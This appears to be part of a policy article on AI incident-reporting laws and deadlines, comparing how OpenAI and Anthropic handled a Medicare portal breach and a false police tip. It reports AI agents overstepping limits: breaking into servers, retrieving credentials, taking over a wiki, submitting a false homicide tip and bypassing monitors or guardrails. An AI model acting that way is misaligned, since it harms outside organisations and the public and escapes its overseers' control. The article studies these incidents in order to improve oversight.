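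NIS2's early warning is probably its most useful feature for AI laws to copy. A company could send three sentences on the first day, saying what the agent did, whom it affected and whether it has stopped. Writing them takes a few minutes and doesn't require a finished investigation.

These rules mostly require the organisation whose data or systems were affected to report the incident. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital's reporting deadline runs from when it learns of the breach. It may learn of the breach only from the developer, so a developer that is slow to notify the hospital can also delay the hospital's report.

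### Recipients, contents and penalties

Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can sue over a failure to report. New York's reports will go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. European reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities.

California's statute lists four items for an incident report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use. The list omits the date of discovery. Officials need that date to tell whether the company met the 15-day limit and how long the incident went unnoticed, so the state should ask for it on the form. The European code calls for much more, including the chain of events, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause.

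The public can't request these reports, but state officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list doesn't include foreign governments or a company whose servers an agent has attacked, and the law doesn't require the developer to tell them.

The maximum penalties are much higher under the EU's AI Act than under the US state laws. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million.

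### The Medicare files

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model, working as an agent, failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then found a way to run its own commands on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

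Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the next three months from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19, around 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
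| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw, tell Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office hears of the breach |
| September 24 | The Australian government makes it public |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's notice came 84 days after the breach. That figure uses the US date for the breach, June 18, and the Australian date for the email's arrival, September 10. Using Australian dates for both gives 83 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to report it.

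OpenAI waited because it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on September 1, but the breach didn't come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report relaying the Guardian's coverage.

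Waiting for a complete account didn't make the report accurate. The September 10 email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this eight days later. But in the statement that IT-Online quotes, OpenAI lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that believed the email might not have rushed to change its passwords. A short warning in August, with corrections as the investigation went on, would have been more useful than one late, inaccurate email.

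The email also went to an inbox for tips from the public. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said that staff checked it once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The portal stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI sent the warning. Governments could shorten such delays by publishing a staffed emergency contact for AI developers, and a law could require developers to use it.

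### The false police tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia website about unsolved murders, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. The model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions banned creating accounts and submitting anything destructive but didn't ban filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

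An Anthropic model's false homicide tip went to spam, so homicide investigators never saw it. According to a police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, and the public learned of it on October 9. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

| Interval | Medicare portal | Police tip |
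|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Detection to notice | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Notice to public disclosure | 14 days | 2 days |

Anthropic was much faster than OpenAI once it knew about the problem, but detection took up almost nine-tenths of the time before the police heard about it, compared with about two-thirds for OpenAI.

### Which deadlines would have helped

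Neither event clearly met the US state tests for a reportable incident, because nobody was hurt. But suppose both had been reportable and the same deadlines had applied to notifying the affected organisation.

| Deadline after detection | Medicare notice due | Days saved | Police notice due | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California) | August 27 | 14 | October 13 | 0 |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breach) | August 17 | 24 | Not a cybersecurity breach | – |
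| 72 hours (New York) | August 15 | 26 | October 1 | 6 |
| 24 hours (as in NIS2's early warning) | August 13 | 28 | September 29 | 8 |

Even under the 24-hour deadline, the Medicare breach would have gone unreported for 55 days and the police tip for 73. In practice the deadline could have saved even less time, because the actual rules require the report to go to a regulator. OpenAI could have reported promptly to California while Services Australia kept running a portal with an open flaw.

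Long delays can also mean that the affected organisation loses evidence. Organisations often keep security logs for 90 days, according to the security executive who criticised the federal guidance in TechRadar. With that retention period, Services Australia would have had about a week left to save its logs. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and logs kept for 90 days would have been gone by then.

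Only better detection can shorten the longest part of the delay. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search through billions of past agent runs. A law could require such searches, for example by giving developers 30 days after a serious incident to check their records for similar events and tell anyone affected. Victims could also check their own systems for breaches. Albanese said Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

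### When the public finds out

Delaying a public announcement for a few days can be justified. If OpenAI had described the Medicare flaw before Services Australia took the portal offline, anyone could have tried to exploit it. The agency removed that danger by taking the portal offline on September 15, but the public heard nothing for another nine days.

Victims sometimes want to limit disclosure too. A Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement, while a minister's staff worried that the company would announce it first. Anthropic left the affected organisations out of its October report partly because some had asked it to, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

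On September 16, OpenAI published a timetable for disclosing misaligned behaviour. According to press coverage that one of the minister's staff summarised at the time, it would publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect an outside organisation go on its "Slow Track", which requires an initial notice "as soon as possible", so the incidents that matter most to outsiders have no fixed deadline. OpenAI could promise to tell the affected organisation within a day and still withhold the technical details for longer.

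A reporting deadline also does little if the company decides that an event doesn't need to be reported. OpenAI officials knew that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki but chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

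### The White House demand

On October 9, 2026, the day Anthropic published its report on the police tip, the White House said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, move quickly to repair any harm, and notify the people and organisations affected. The demand came from its new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI development and safety. California's law does not require companies to notify those affected, and Services Australia would have benefited most from that requirement.

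The legal basis is weak. The task force called reporting a national security duty and said it wasn't voluntary, but nothing was specified about monitoring compliance or punishing a company that refuses, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays other agencies' coverage. A statement from a White House task force can't create a fine by itself, and the FRONTIER Act is still only a bill. The government can also apply pressure as a customer of several developers. OpenAI, for example, has a defence contract worth up to $200 million, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026).

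A requirement to report "immediately" also needs a starting point. Anthropic contacted the task force on October 9 about incidents it had discovered in late September. The company was well over a week late if the duty to report begins at discovery, but it could argue that it was on time if the duty begins only when staff have confirmed what happened.

A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer points out that this covers more than the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued the next day. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, for example.

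The guidance's last three practices ask companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance also creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. A company could therefore soon have two federal reporting routes as well as its state and European ones. Michael's process would help most if it let developers report to one place and forwarded each report to the agencies that need it.

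### What should follow a report

NIST distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Incident reporting is a one-way notice to an authority within a set period, usually so that officials can oversee the industry. Incident response is containing the damage as it happens. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and government. A developer can report an incident on time without warning competitors exposed to the same fault.

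GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent back to its operator, plan how to fix what failed and share the lessons across the industry. Someone would also check that they carried out the plan. The EU's reporting regime doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons, so European authorities could have filed OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face and taken no further action.

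Companies have arranged some investigations themselves. Anthropic gave METR an initial eight weeks to examine its models' break-ins, with an option to extend, whereas the outside researchers at OpenAI had six days. Anthropic's own inquiry found two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Other developers could test for the first problem now by adding signs of a real network to a supposed simulation and checking whether their models stop.

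But a company that invites an investigator can set the terms of the investigation, and even members of Congress have struggled to get answers. US Representative Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had withheld the logs he asked for and hadn't fully answered most of his questions. One question was how often an internal model had acted outside its authorised container in the past year. Anthropic may have had security reasons for keeping the logs private, but a yearly total would reveal little to an attacker.

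An investigator with legal powers could settle such disputes. The US Cyber Safety Review Board examined major cybersecurity incidents until the administration cut it in January 2025. Under the 2025 national security proposal, an agency would first help contain the harm from an incident, then have the authority to demand the information it needs to find the cause. Its findings would be used to strengthen defences.

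### Reports filed so far

Official figures should begin to appear in 2027, when California starts publishing its anonymised annual summary and the New York and Illinois duties take effect. The reports known so far include two that OpenAI sent to European authorities, about Hugging Face and the German wiki.

According to an Axios report cited by Mother Jones, OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of events in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails. Most came from safety testing and aren't known to have caused tangible harm. The roughly 30 disclosures counted in TechRadar are a tiny fraction of these events. Nobody outside the companies can say how many of the undisclosed events should have been reported.

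California's first summary may therefore show very few incident reports, perhaps none. That would be consistent with safe models, but a high reporting threshold and poor detection could produce the same result. The summary would be more informative if the state also published how many reports came from the public and how long companies took to detect each incident.

### Safe harbours and liability

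A safe harbour gives limited legal protection to someone who meets set conditions, such as reporting a problem promptly and honestly. GovAI recommends trying one for AI incidents because a frank report can be used against the company that wrote it. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over Hugging Face from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, an AI safety group, as well as the one from California's attorney general. OpenAI calls the group's lawsuit "completely without merit".

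A company can have a financial incentive not to report an incident. In a hypothetical case, reporting would cost the company $10 million in legal claims. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that an outsider will discover the incident and the company will lose $30 million. Silence then has an expected cost of $6 million, so a company that cares only about money will stay silent. California's maximum fine of $1 million would raise that expected cost to only $6.2 million, which is still less than the cost of reporting.

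A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $4 million would make it cheaper for companies to report an incident than to hide it. Heavier penalties that doubled the loss for companies caught hiding one to $60 million would have the same effect, since hiding an incident would then cost $12 million on average. Lawmakers can use both measures.

The case for liability is that a company should pay for the damage it causes, and that the prospect of paying makes it more careful. A broad safe harbour could let a developer run a reckless test, report the incident and avoid compensating the victim. OpenAI's record also suggests that it sometimes doesn't disclose incidents until someone else discovers them, so legal protection alone may not make developers candid.

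Existing law doesn't always cover these cases. According to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026), Pennsylvania makes it an offence for "a person" to knowingly give false information to the police. A prosecutor would have trouble applying that to a tip that no employee knew about. The public would lose very little if Anthropic were protected from this charge, but protecting OpenAI from a claim for the cost of rebuilding Hugging Face's servers would leave Hugging Face with a large expense.

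Older safe harbours have similar limits. American pilots who report a mistake to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. CIRCIA keeps the incident report itself out of evidence in court, so a company isn't punished for writing a clear one, but a plaintiff can still use the company's other records, such as emails and logs, to prove what happened.

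An AI version could protect the report and reduce regulatory fines, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. To qualify, a developer would have to tell both the regulator and the victim within 72 hours of detecting the incident, preserve its logs and correct its account as it learned more. Neither company would have qualified in the two cases here, because OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia and Anthropic waited nine days to tell the police.
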